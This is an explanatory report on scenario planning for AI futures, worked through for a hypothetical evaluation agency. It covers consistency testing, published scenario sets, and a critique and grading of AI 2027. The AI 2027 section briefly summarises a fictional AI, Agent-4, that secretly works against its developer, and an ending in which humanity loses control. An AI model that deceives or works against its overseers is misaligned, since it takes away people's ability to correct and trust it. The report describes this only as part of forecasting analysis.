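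The paper draws on interviews with nine specialists in computer science or robotics from four continents, who were asked what they expected AI to be able and unable to do by 2030, and on what evidence. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the draft. The specialists expected levels of performance that matched the two middle paths, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some considered the fastest path possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even in the following decades. They had little confidence in their ability to predict when particular capabilities would arrive, and the paper assigns no probabilities. Nine interviews are too few to show how common each view is.

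A set of levels is easy to compare with measurements, so planners can quickly see when it is out of date. This paper used information up to October 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. That is already three times the software figure for the stalled path in 2030. On the agency's fast and slow trend lines, the best systems would reach 560 hours between the end of 2027 and spring 2029, well before mid-2030. The agency can still use the descriptions of the four paths but should not use their dates for software.

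The weakness of this approach is that all abilities rise and fall together. Hobbs and colleagues correct for this with variants. "Forgetful AI", a variant of the continued-progress path, is good at many things but bad at learning after training. "Digital-Only AI" makes similar progress on computer tasks but hardly any in handling physical objects. These variants would change which tests the agency writes, but they don't cover how many developers there will be or whether the agency may examine their systems.

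A Canadian set of scenarios adds such conditions only where they matter most. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a workshop for about 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five paths for capability and adds two more variables, how well people can control the systems and how many developers are at the frontier. The workshop's five scenarios do not cover all the combinations. Two stop short of human-level AI. The other three involve artificial superintelligence, which far surpasses people, and differ in whether two or more actors control it, one actor does or nobody does. The organisers chose the scenarios to highlight neglected risks, so the fact that three of the five involve superintelligence does not imply a 60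 per cent chance of it.

### All combinations

Morphological analysis means listing every combination of outcomes for several uncertainties and removing the contradictory ones. The Government Office for Science used it, along with workshops, to build its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. Five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The June 2026 set has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations.

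The agency's three uncertainties with three states each make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Instead of judging all 27, it looks for pairs of states that cannot occur together. It rules out two:

- Fast progress with twenty or more frontier developers, because a company whose systems do its research would pull ahead, and few rivals could pay to keep up.
- Slow progress with compulsory examination of internal systems, because these would be hardly better than the public ones, and parliament would see little reason to inspect them.

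Each pair removes three combinations, one for each state of the remaining uncertainty. Progress cannot be both fast and slow, so no combination contains both pairs, and 27 − 6 = 21 remain. If one combination had contained both pairs, the agency would have subtracted it twice, and the correct count would be 22.

The second judgement is open to challenge, because strict inspection might be the reason progress is slow. If a reviewer convinces the agency of this, three combinations return, bringing the field to 24. Planners should therefore record why they remove each pair and whether it is impossible or only seems unlikely.

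Scenario planners should also record when they remove a combination for convenience. The Centre for Future Generations left out worlds with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, but it did not consider these worlds unlikely. Someone who read only the finished scenarios might conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse.

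Ruling out pairs of factor values often leaves most of the choice of scenarios to judgement. The Centre's nine yes-or-no factors make 512 combinations, and applying the four exclusions it describes (three pairs and one set of three) would still leave 210. The Centre reduced the rest to about ten by grouping similar cases and deciding which differences mattered to policymakers. An outsider can check each exclusion, but could reasonably group the remaining combinations differently.

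### A stricter test of consistency

Testing states in pairs can miss combinations that would not last. Fast progress might be compatible with voluntary examination, and voluntary examination with eight developers, even though the three together would soon change into something else. Cross-impact balances test whole combinations by scoring how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other uncertainties. The table gives the agency's illustrative scores, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

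| Influence of | On progress: slow / steady / fast | On developers: 3 / 8 / 20+ | On examination: voluntary / before release / internal too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | – | −2 / 0 / +2 | +2 / 0 / −2 |
| Steady progress | – | −1 / +2 / −1 | −1 / +1 / 0 |
| Fast progress | – | +3 / −1 / −2 | −2 / 0 / +2 |
| Three developers | −2 / 0 / +2 | – | −1 / 0 / +1 |
| Eight developers | −1 / +1 / 0 | – | 0 / +1 / −1 |
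| Twenty or more | +1 / 0 / −1 | – | +1 / 0 / −1 |
| Voluntary | 0 / 0 / 0 | −1 / 0 / +1 | – |
| Before release | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | – |
| Internal too | +1 / 0 / −1 | +1 / 0 / −1 | – |

To test a combination, the agency adds up the influences on each state:

impact score of a state = sum of the scores it receives from the chosen states of all the other uncertainties

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) defines a combination as consistent if, for every uncertainty, the chosen state has the highest impact score or ties for it.

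The combination of slow progress, three developers and compulsory examination before release contains neither of the forbidden pairs, but it still fails. Having three developers adds −2 to the score for slow progress, 0 to the middle state and +2 to fast progress, while the examination rule adds nothing. Fast progress therefore scores higher than the chosen slow progress. The combination also fails on the other two uncertainties, because twenty or more developers scores higher than three, and voluntary examination scores higher than compulsory.

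With only 27 combinations, it is easier to test them all than to repair an inconsistent one by changing each uncertainty to its highest-scoring state. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) warns that such repairs often create new inconsistencies, because each change alters the pressure on the other uncertainties. Here the first repair produces fast progress, twenty or more developers and voluntary examination, which includes a pair the agency has ruled out. The second produces slow progress, three developers and examination of internal systems, which includes the other forbidden pair. The third returns to the result of the first, so further repairs would alternate between these two combinations indefinitely.

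Three pass:

- slow progress, twenty or more developers, voluntary examination
- steady progress, eight developers, examination before release
- fast progress, three developers, examination of internal systems too

The test is stricter than removing pairs, but it depends on 54 subjective scores. It also rules out a world the agency has good reason to consider, in which investors withdraw, progress slows and developers merge until three are left. The table has no entry for investment, so nothing in it can produce that outcome. The agency could add investment as a fourth uncertainty, or treat a collapse in investment as a temporary shock that changes the scores.

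Experts normally supply the scores in workshops. The 2026 study instead uses AI-simulated expert panels, which would make it easy to repeat the test with different scores. But agreement among language models is only weak evidence that an answer is right, as it is on a forecasting panel.

A combination that fails the test can still be useful, because the failure shows which part of the scenario lacks a cause. Suppose progress is steady, twenty or more developers compete and examination is compulsory before release. The examination rule passes, and progress falls short by only one point. The number of developers falls short by three, because the agency expects rising costs to drive most of them out. To use this scenario, the agency has to explain who pays for so many developers.

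### How a set can mislead

The agency's uncertainties are too closely linked. In the three consistent combinations, anyone who knows the speed of progress can infer the number of developers and the law, so the three uncertainties behave like one. The combinations also offer a comfortable middle case. An official who sees slow, steady and fast side by side will probably plan only for steady, and the set then works as a single forecast.

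Uncertainties can also move together less visibly. The Government Office for Science says in its glossary that axes should be independent of each other. It scores its 2026 scenarios as follows:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
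| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In every scenario where capability is 3 or more, adoption is at least 4. The Office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, and that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or if legal, organisational or cultural barriers persist. The set therefore leaves out a future close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. With this set, the agency would miss a case that matters to it, in which a few developers use very powerful systems internally while hospitals and most firms hardly use AI.

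Planners can introduce a similar gap when they adapt a set of scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI, so it assumed high capability and worked only with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It could study those three in detail, but it could not use them to test whether a hospital's plans would fail if AI never became good enough.

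The Office also leaves out new British government intervention so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios. This makes sense for the government as a whole, but it partly explains the Office's finding that AI could cause serious harm without government intervention. It also means that a British evaluation agency would find no scenario in which parliament had made examination compulsory. An organisation should leave out its own decisions and include those of others, even other parts of the same government. The agency's scenarios therefore include the law but not its own hiring or investment in automated testing.

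### Writing the scenarios and having them reviewed

A list of states becomes a scenario when the writer explains how the world got there. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its scenarios year by year, and some share an opening until an event separates them, so readers can see which event to watch for. In the Plateau scenario, a leading company completes a huge training run in mid-2027. In one ending the run brings only modest gains and investors flee, and in the other it succeeds and a rival then releases a similar model openly.

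The Centre also states each scenario's assumptions and estimates the computing power used in the largest training run. That computing power initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Take-off", and growth slows over time in both. Such figures can help readers spot contradictions they might miss in prose, such as a company training a far larger model when investment is scarce. The Centre advises comparing the curves with each other instead of relying on any single value.

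Reviewers can change the set of scenarios. Twenty experts commented on the Centre's drafts. The Centre had assumed that an AI arms race between states would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers suggested that rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long, tense standoff. The arms race scenario now has two endings, one in open conflict and one in a standoff. The Centre excluded people directly employed in the industry to avoid commercial influence, but they also know the most about unreleased systems. Other organisations ask people outside the field. The health department interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about its scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which covers its earlier set, includes a study of how the public saw those scenarios.

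A planner who finds the same futures in several sets should not count each set as separate evidence, because their contributors overlap. Hobbs and Docherty, the OECD paper's first two authors, contributed to the Centre's review, as did Cass-Beggs. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised on both the Centre's scenarios and the British ones. These contributors know the field well but may share its blind spots.

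### From 2030 to 2035

The OECD, Canadian and British scenario sets all describe 2030. Each British scenario also ends with an "Outlook to 2040", and several of these suggest how the scenario could turn into something else. This is a better way to reach 2035 than continuing every trend for five more years, which would be easiest but would keep slow worlds slow and make concentrated markets ever more concentrated.

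| Scenario in 2030 | What keeps it in place | How it could change by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Existing AI designs have reached their limits | Researchers find a new design, and a sudden breakthrough surprises institutions |
| Augmented Growth | Law, custom and practical limits keep people involved in most tasks | Society gets used to AI, and these reasons no longer protect many jobs |
| Transformation Economy | People still do part of AI research | AI takes over all of it, and systems suddenly far surpass experts |
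| Take-Off | The United States leads and controls the best systems | Conflict disrupts the supply of chips, and rivals catch up |

The outlooks name possibilities and rarely say when in the decade they would happen. The Office itself warns that outcomes become significantly more uncertain over this period. A planner can turn them into scenarios for 2035 in four steps:

1. Name what holds the scenario in place in 2030.
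2. Write one continuation in which it lasts until 2035 and one in which it fails.
3. Give the failure a date, and allow time for laws, buildings and training to follow.
4. Test the new combination for consistency, and keep it only if it would change a decision.

The third step matters because a new training method could spread among developers within months, while parliament might need two years to pass a law. A scenario can therefore spend several years in a combination that fails the consistency test, such as fast progress with three developers and voluntary examination. The scores strongly favour a law on internal systems, but until parliament passes it, the agency lacks the legal power to do its job when that job is hardest.

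*AI-Simulated Expert Panels* covers 2025 to 2050 and includes shocks that change the scores within a period. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) also adapts the test to successive periods. An agency with three uncertainties can do much the same by hand, by scoring 2030 and 2035 separately and checking which influences have changed.

### The agency's three scenarios

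The agency keeps the slow and fast combinations that passed the test. It replaces the comfortable middle combination with the crowded, regulated market and adds the missing cause. Any two of the resulting scenarios differ on at least two of the three uncertainties. All details are illustrative.

**Many modest systems.** From 2030, shortages of electricity and chips prevent larger training runs, and the best systems level off at projects that would take one person about half a year. Other companies catch up, and by 2032 there are 25 developers with roughly equal systems. Several publish theirs for anyone to download. Parliament sees no urgent danger and leaves examination voluntary. The agency tests some of the original models, but most harm comes from versions that users have modified and the agency has never seen.

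**Three closed laboratories.** In 2030 one developer's systems take over most of its research, and only two rivals have enough computing power to keep up. All three keep their best systems for internal use and sell weaker ones. Examination stays voluntary until an internal system causes a serious accident in 2032. A 2033 law gives the agency access to all internal systems, but by then these systems can produce work that no person can fully check.

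**The long queue.** Parliament makes examination before release compulsory in 2029. Progress continues steadily. Many governments do not want to depend on foreign AI, so they pay for national developers and share computing power among them, which keeps 22 companies at the frontier. Each wants to release its models quickly, but the agency cannot examine them fast enough. To avoid waiting, some developers begin to describe new models as updates.

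| In 2035 | Many modest systems | Three closed laboratories | The long queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems the agency is asked to examine | 10 of 60 released | 6, checked continuously | 40 |
| Longest tasks the tests must cover | Half a year for one person | Too long for people to mark | Several years for a team |
| Legal power | None | Access to internal systems | Can block a release |
| Main difficulty | Modified copies | Judging the results | Volume |

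The table doesn't give the number of evaluators because that number depends partly on how much the agency invests in automated testing, which is one of the decisions the scenarios are supposed to test.

The Many modest systems scenario also gets a second ending, based on the outlook for Slow Burn. In 2033 researchers find a training method that needs far less computing power, and all 25 developers can use it within a year. The agency had ruled out fast progress with more than twenty developers because few companies could afford to keep up. It now faces both, so it restores the three combinations that include them to its list.

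## Detailed storylines, and whether scenarios improve judgement

Each of the agency's three scenarios fits in a paragraph. Some writers instead follow a single future month by month, with dates, figures and characters. Such a storyline shows how one event could lead to the next, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true as written. Readers may still be more confident in it than they should be. Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether scenarios improve judgement, and the results depend on what they measured.

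### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

The best-known AI storyline is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose successive systems take over more and more of its research. In early 2026 OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that the latest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and managers and government officials have to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits in two. In the "race" ending, as Semafor puts it, "Humanity doesn't make it", while in the "slowdown" ending people remain in control.

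*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending, and its authors then threw the draft away and started again. For 2025 and 2026 they relied heavily on straight-line extrapolations of computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 they assumed that AI would speed up AI research, and raised the trend lines accordingly. Separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security support the story. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these supplements turn a "cool story" into a contribution based on research.

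AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In each exercise, 8 to 14 players spend four hours acting out what happens after April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project reports that most games end with superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. The games can reveal moves that a lone writer would miss, but they are weak evidence of how likely each ending is, because the organisers choose the starting point and the players are mostly people who already follow AI.

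The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control, starting from the same point in October 2027. They recommend neither course. Both endings follow the same rapid progress, so an agency that used only these two scenarios would have none in which progress is slow.

### What the authors claimed

The project said its goal was predictive accuracy, but its claims about dates were more modest than the title suggests. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the events, or close to it, but their median estimates were later. Both can be true if, for example, 2027 has a 15 per cent chance and no other year has more. The events would then still be 85 per cent likely to happen in some other year or never, and the median could easily be 2030. In November 2025 the project added a note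 explaining this to the top of the story.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but working out a specific hypothesis is useful even if it is unlikely. When the team began writing, 2027 was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median, which had moved later by the time they published. The team also thought that the progress they placed in 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. They regarded April 2027 as the last point in the story that came anywhere near a robust prediction.

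Part of *AI 2027*'s credibility comes from a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 for the years to 2026. It anticipated models reasoning in written steps, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The project concedes that the 2021 scenario also got many things wrong. This is a good record for one forecaster, but weak evidence that storylines in general are reliable, because people mostly remember the old scenarios that turned out well.

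### Objections to the models

The most detailed attack on the timelines forecast came from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One objection concerns a version of the model in which each doubling of the task horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the time for n doublings is

d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

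As n grows, this approaches 10d but never exceeds it. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one hour or twelve.

The starting point therefore has little influence on the forecast, which depends mostly on the choice of an accelerating curve. Under this rule, a system with a 12-hour horizon needs about 22 months to reach a year of work (2,000 hours), and one with a 1-hour horizon needs about 27. With a steady four-month doubling time, the gap between them would be 14 months instead of 6.

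The authors defended the acceleration by arguing that longer tasks require fewer and fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas going from one minute to two hours takes a great deal of learning. They don't consider an infinite horizon absurd, because it would describe a system that could handle projects of any length. This reasonably supports some acceleration, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10 per cent less time. METR's measurements can't settle the matter either, because the faster progress since 2024 fits continuing acceleration and a single change to a faster steady rate equally well.

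The project also admitted that a graph it had shared to illustrate the forecast showed the wrong trajectory. It has since replaced the model with the one that produced its current dates. Unusually for a scenario team, it had also offered readers $100 for each error they found, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

FutureSearch, which had supplied independent forecasts for the project's research, later questioned the story's account of the companies' motives. According to a copy of its article in the Longterm Wiki, it argued that developers might care more about commercial success than about the race to AGI, and that most were not devoting resources to using AI internally to reach AGI sooner. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that AI was already speeding up the company's research considerably by October 2026,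 which counts against this objection, at least for Anthropic.

### Grading the story against events

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading developer's valuation reaches $500 billion in the story about two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach it, roughly a third of the pace.

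| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors put the overall pace at about 65 per cent, averaging over categories of prediction. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, because seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figure because they consider computing power less informative than direct signs of ability. Their reason is sensible, but the example shows how much a grade can depend on weights that the graders choose after seeing the results.

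A score can also look bad because the test is faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A system that solved every problem correctly without having seen the expected answers might therefore have scored only about 84 per cent, so the prediction of 85 per cent was close to the test's practical limit.

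The result for task horizons depends on which line counts as the prediction. The 80 per cent horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the line in the faulty graph. The speed-up of AI research scored worst. According to a grader's reply published by Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, and less because growth had been slow.

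Most of the descriptive predictions also held up, but some were easy to get right. The authors note that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. Readers found other passages too vague to grade. One asked how the authors could take credit for predicting a lead of zero to two months without naming the leading company. The prediction that developers would update models "frequently" also drew a complaint, because the word could mean every few months or every day.

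The authors used the grade to adjust the story's dates. In the story, AI takes over AI research during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the takeover would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and found that events were moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the story. Dividing the original periods by those rates, the takeover would begin between March and October 2027 and end between May 2028 and March 2029, before any allowance for slower growth.

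This adjustment assumes that everything moves at one pace, but the results for 2026 suggest otherwise. In the story, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). However, the original model implied an 80 per cent horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 3 hours in the spring, and two more doublings by December would make 12. The project's newer model gives a horizon of about a year for the same date in the same story, so even precise figures can leave open what would count as being on schedule.

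The story has so far described the near future well, although its authors did the grading. Its most distinctive claims are about 2027 and remain untested. In February, the authors guessed that even at the end of 2026 nobody could be highly confident whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

### A newer scenario that recommends a course

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another long scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. It describes what the authors think governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to hold back frontier development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The authors consider this plausible enough to aim for but do not predict it. As of its latest post in October, the AI Futures Project had listed no further scenario.

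*AI 2040* describes what Voros calls a preferred future, so it is better judged by whether the plan would work and whether anyone would adopt it than by the accuracy of its dates. One commenter on the announcement argues that the plan assumes politicians will, by 2028, have accepted the AI safety community's view of the race with China. The commenter also asks why no branch has the American government take over the AI companies, which might be easier to promise in an election. An agency could use the scenario to work out what inspectors would need under an agreement like the one it describes, but the 2040 date is not a reason to prepare more slowly.

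### Why detail lowers the odds and raises belief

A storyline comes true as written only if all its steps happen. If it has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the chance of the whole is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, or 35 per cent

If each step in a story has a 90 per cent chance of following from the previous ones, a twenty-step story has a 12 per cent chance of happening in full. Even a ten-step story needs a probability of about 93 per cent at each step to be as likely as not. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps if one counts the theft, the leak and the committee's decision, so its exact sequence was always very unlikely.

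The rule applies to the whole story, but the story's main outcome is more likely because it can also happen in other ways. Suppose the ten steps end with a company automating most of its research, and that this would still have a 40 per cent chance if any step failed. The outcome then has a probability of 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 61 per cent. A critic can misuse the rule by dividing a likely event into many steps and giving each a low probability, forgetting that the later steps become much more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

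People often judge a detailed storyline to be more likely than a single event within it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for a break in relations and 0.47 per cent for an invasion followed by a break. The combination cannot be more likely, because every case of it includes a break in relations. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

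Goodwin and Wright cite a similar finding by the psychologist Willem Wagenaar, that judges and juries decide whether the prosecution's story is a good one instead of weighing the probability of guilt. Goodwin and Wright think storytelling is a natural way to make sense of uncertainty, which helps explain why managers like scenario planning. They also warn that it can make people too confident that a detailed scenario will happen.

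### What the experiments measured

Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, tried to make use of this weakness. In experiments he describes in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), he asked management students for ranges around uncertain quantities and found that the ranges generally widened when the students worked with scenarios. He attributes this to scenarios making unusual outcomes feel more probable, which counteracts people's usual overconfidence. But a wider range is an improvement only if the first was too narrow, and to test that, researchers have to compare many ranges with the true values.

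Tetlock found that the same effect can make experts' probabilities less coherent. In studies he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts estimated the probabilities of possible futures for countries such as Canada, then worked through detailed scenarios of how each could come about. Afterwards, they raised so many of their estimates that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who normally forecast better, were more affected than those committed to one big theory, because they found more of the scenarios convincing.

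The two results are compatible. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening, a vivid scenario may improve the estimate of someone who started at 2 per cent, but may push someone who started at 10 per cent up to 25 per cent. An organiser usually can't tell which has happened, but can check whether the probabilities add up.

Other experiments tested whether scenarios protect people from a misleading presentation of a problem. Managers may choose differently when the same plan "saves 60 jobs of 100" than when it "loses 40". In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf gave management students a business decision and found that this framing effect was weaker among those who had used scenario planning. This is evidence of better reasoning about a decision, but not of better forecasts. Some of the benefit may come from hearing different viewpoints,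 with or without scenarios. Goodwin and Wright describe a laboratory study by Ilan Yaniv in which the framing effect was stronger in groups whose members had all seen the same framing than in groups whose members had seen different ones.

Students in a classroom have little at stake and no experience of the industry. Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and colleagues therefore ran experiments with practitioners, reported in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015). The experts judged investments in transport infrastructure before and after using scenarios in a workshop. Their confidence did not change systematically. They favoured an investment more if it proved useful in the scenario and less if it did not, and after using several scenarios they tended to prefer flexible options. It would take decades to find out whether their new choices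 were better, and an organiser who presents a single scenario may simply be steering people towards the investments that suit it.

Organisations would most like to know whether scenario planning improves their performance. When Goodwin and Wright reviewed the evidence in 2010, they found only one study of this question, which compared companies' use of scenarios with their results. It had usable replies from 22 water companies and 25 IT consultancies. Goodwin and Wright considered this too few for even a tentative conclusion. A larger study of this kind would still have to account for the possibility that well-run companies are more likely to use scenario planning.

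Researchers have tested Delphi much more directly. In a review that Goodwin and Wright cite, Delphi panels were more accurate than simple averages of separate opinions in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. In one experiment, panellists who received reasons along with the figures changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to reduce the error. The evidence that structured forecasting makes numbers more accurate is therefore better than the evidence that scenarios do, which is mostly about how people see a decision and which options they prefer.

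### The dispute over probabilities

The Government Office for Science assigns no likelihoods to its five scenarios for 2030. Many planners also leave them out because readers tend to plan for whichever scenario is rated most likely and ignore the rest. Omitting likelihoods does not prevent this, since readers form their own ideas about what is likely, but it avoids giving one scenario official support.

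Goodwin and Wright offer a deeper reason, distinguishing an unlikely event from one whose probability nobody can estimate well. A particular set of numbers in the British lottery had a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of being drawn, and because this figure is exact, people can plan rationally around it. For rare events with large effects, past cases are few or come from a world that has since changed. Experts also get no regular feedback on their estimates of such events, whereas American weather forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities partly because they soon find out whether it rained. A badly wrong probability can lead an organisation to spend the wrong amount.

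Goodwin and Wright's own experience shows that scenario planning can fail on the same events. Months before the American subprime crisis, in which many risky home loans failed, one of them ran a scenario exercise with the directors of a large European bank's mortgage business. The directors mentioned no factors that could lead to the crisis, and the bank was considering more lending of this kind. Goodwin and Wright think such exercises need outsiders with contrary views, but admit they cannot know whether an outsider would have raised the possibility of the crisis. They also propose imagining an extremely bad or good result for each of the organisation's objectives and working backwards to a chain of events that could produce it, though a scenario still won't help with an event whose causes none of the participants can imagine.

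Forecasters reply that a set of unweighted scenarios cannot guide spending. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £10 million in one scenario but do nothing in the others. On average it pays for itself if that scenario's chance is above 10 per cent. An organisation that buys the precaution is acting as if the chance were higher, and one that refuses is acting as if it were lower, even if neither writes down a number. (There are decision rules that use no probabilities, but they require other judgements, such as how much weight to give the worst case.)

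Forecasters can also partly address the problem of rare events by breaking one down into more common events that would have to come first, estimating the probability of each from past cases, and multiplying the probabilities. Goodwin and Wright consider this helpful but point out that the result depends on having the right causal chain. They say scenarios also depend on beliefs about causes. Unlike a scenario, though, a forecaster's chain produces a probability that others can check and later score.

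The calculation with the precaution also shows that a rough probability is often enough. An organisation only needs to know whether the chance is clearly above or below 10 per cent, so a panel that cannot choose between 25 and 50 per cent has still answered the question. If the panel's estimates run from 2 to 30 per cent, it has not answered the question, and the organisation should say so instead of publishing the middle of the range. Planners are therefore right not to give a probability for a detailed story about 2034, but that is a weak reason to avoid giving one for any event in it.

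### Weights on broad trajectories

One compromise is to give probabilities to broad classes of future but not to the details within them. *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), appliedAI Institute's outlook for European decision-makers, does this for the next 36 months. In August 2026 it gave a 5 per cent probability to a plateau in AI capabilities, 50 per cent to progress at the recent pace and 45 per cent to accelerated progress. The three classes differ only in the speed of progress, and the institute treats policy and adoption as consequences. The probabilities can add up to 100 per cent because the classes don't overlap and together cover every case, whereas three detailed stories would leave out nearly all possible futures.

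The institute then sorts 33 measures by the classes in which they would be worth taking.

| Group | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worth taking in every class | 20 | Digital identities that distinguish people from AI |
| Worth taking unless progress reaches a plateau (95%) | 8 | Defences against cyberattacks by AI agents |
| Worth taking only if progress accelerates (45%) | 5 | Emergency sources of tax revenue |

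The percentage weights do not determine how the measures are grouped. Changing them to 20, 50 and 30 per cent would change the labels but leave every measure in its group. The weights would matter if the institute compared them with costs, as in the example of the £1 million precaution. Even a measure that is useful in every class can cost more than it saves.

The boundaries between the classes are also too vague to score. The institute describes continued progress as "steady but not explosive" and accelerated progress as compounding rapidly, but gives no test result or growth rate that separates them. If task horizons doubled every three months until 2029, two people could disagree about which class had come true. A threshold would fix this. For example, progress could count as accelerated if the doubling time stays below three months for a year. A threshold would also let the institute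 check over time whether its weights are accurate.

### Conditional forecasts inside scenarios

Another compromise is to assign no probability to the scenario as a whole and ask experts conditional questions about particular events within it, such as how likely parliament is to give inspectors access to companies' internal systems if progress is fast. Experts can answer these questions even if they think the scenario is unlikely.

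The agency combines both methods (all figures are illustrative). Its panellists read the three scenarios, then estimate the chances of slow, steady and fast progress in 2031–2035, as defined for the scenarios, each on a separate page. The median answers are 35, 50 and 45 per cent, which add up to 130, as Tetlock would have expected. The organiser could divide each figure by 1.3, but this would assume that the stories had inflated all three in the same proportion. Instead, the organiser shows the panellists the three questions side by side, asks them to distribute exactly 100 points, and averages their answers, which keeps the total at 100.

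| Progress | Weight | Chance of legal access to internal systems by the end of 2033 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Steady | 45% | 15% | 6.75% |
| Fast | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | | 23% |

Training a small team for such access would cost £1 million and save about £10 million if the law passed, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the law passing is above 10 per cent. The agency thinks the estimate of 23 per cent could be off by more than ten points. But if it moves 20 points of weight from fast to slow progress, the total is still 14 per cent. The total falls below 10 per cent only if the panel has greatly overestimated the chance of fast progress or of the law, so the team is a reasonable expense.

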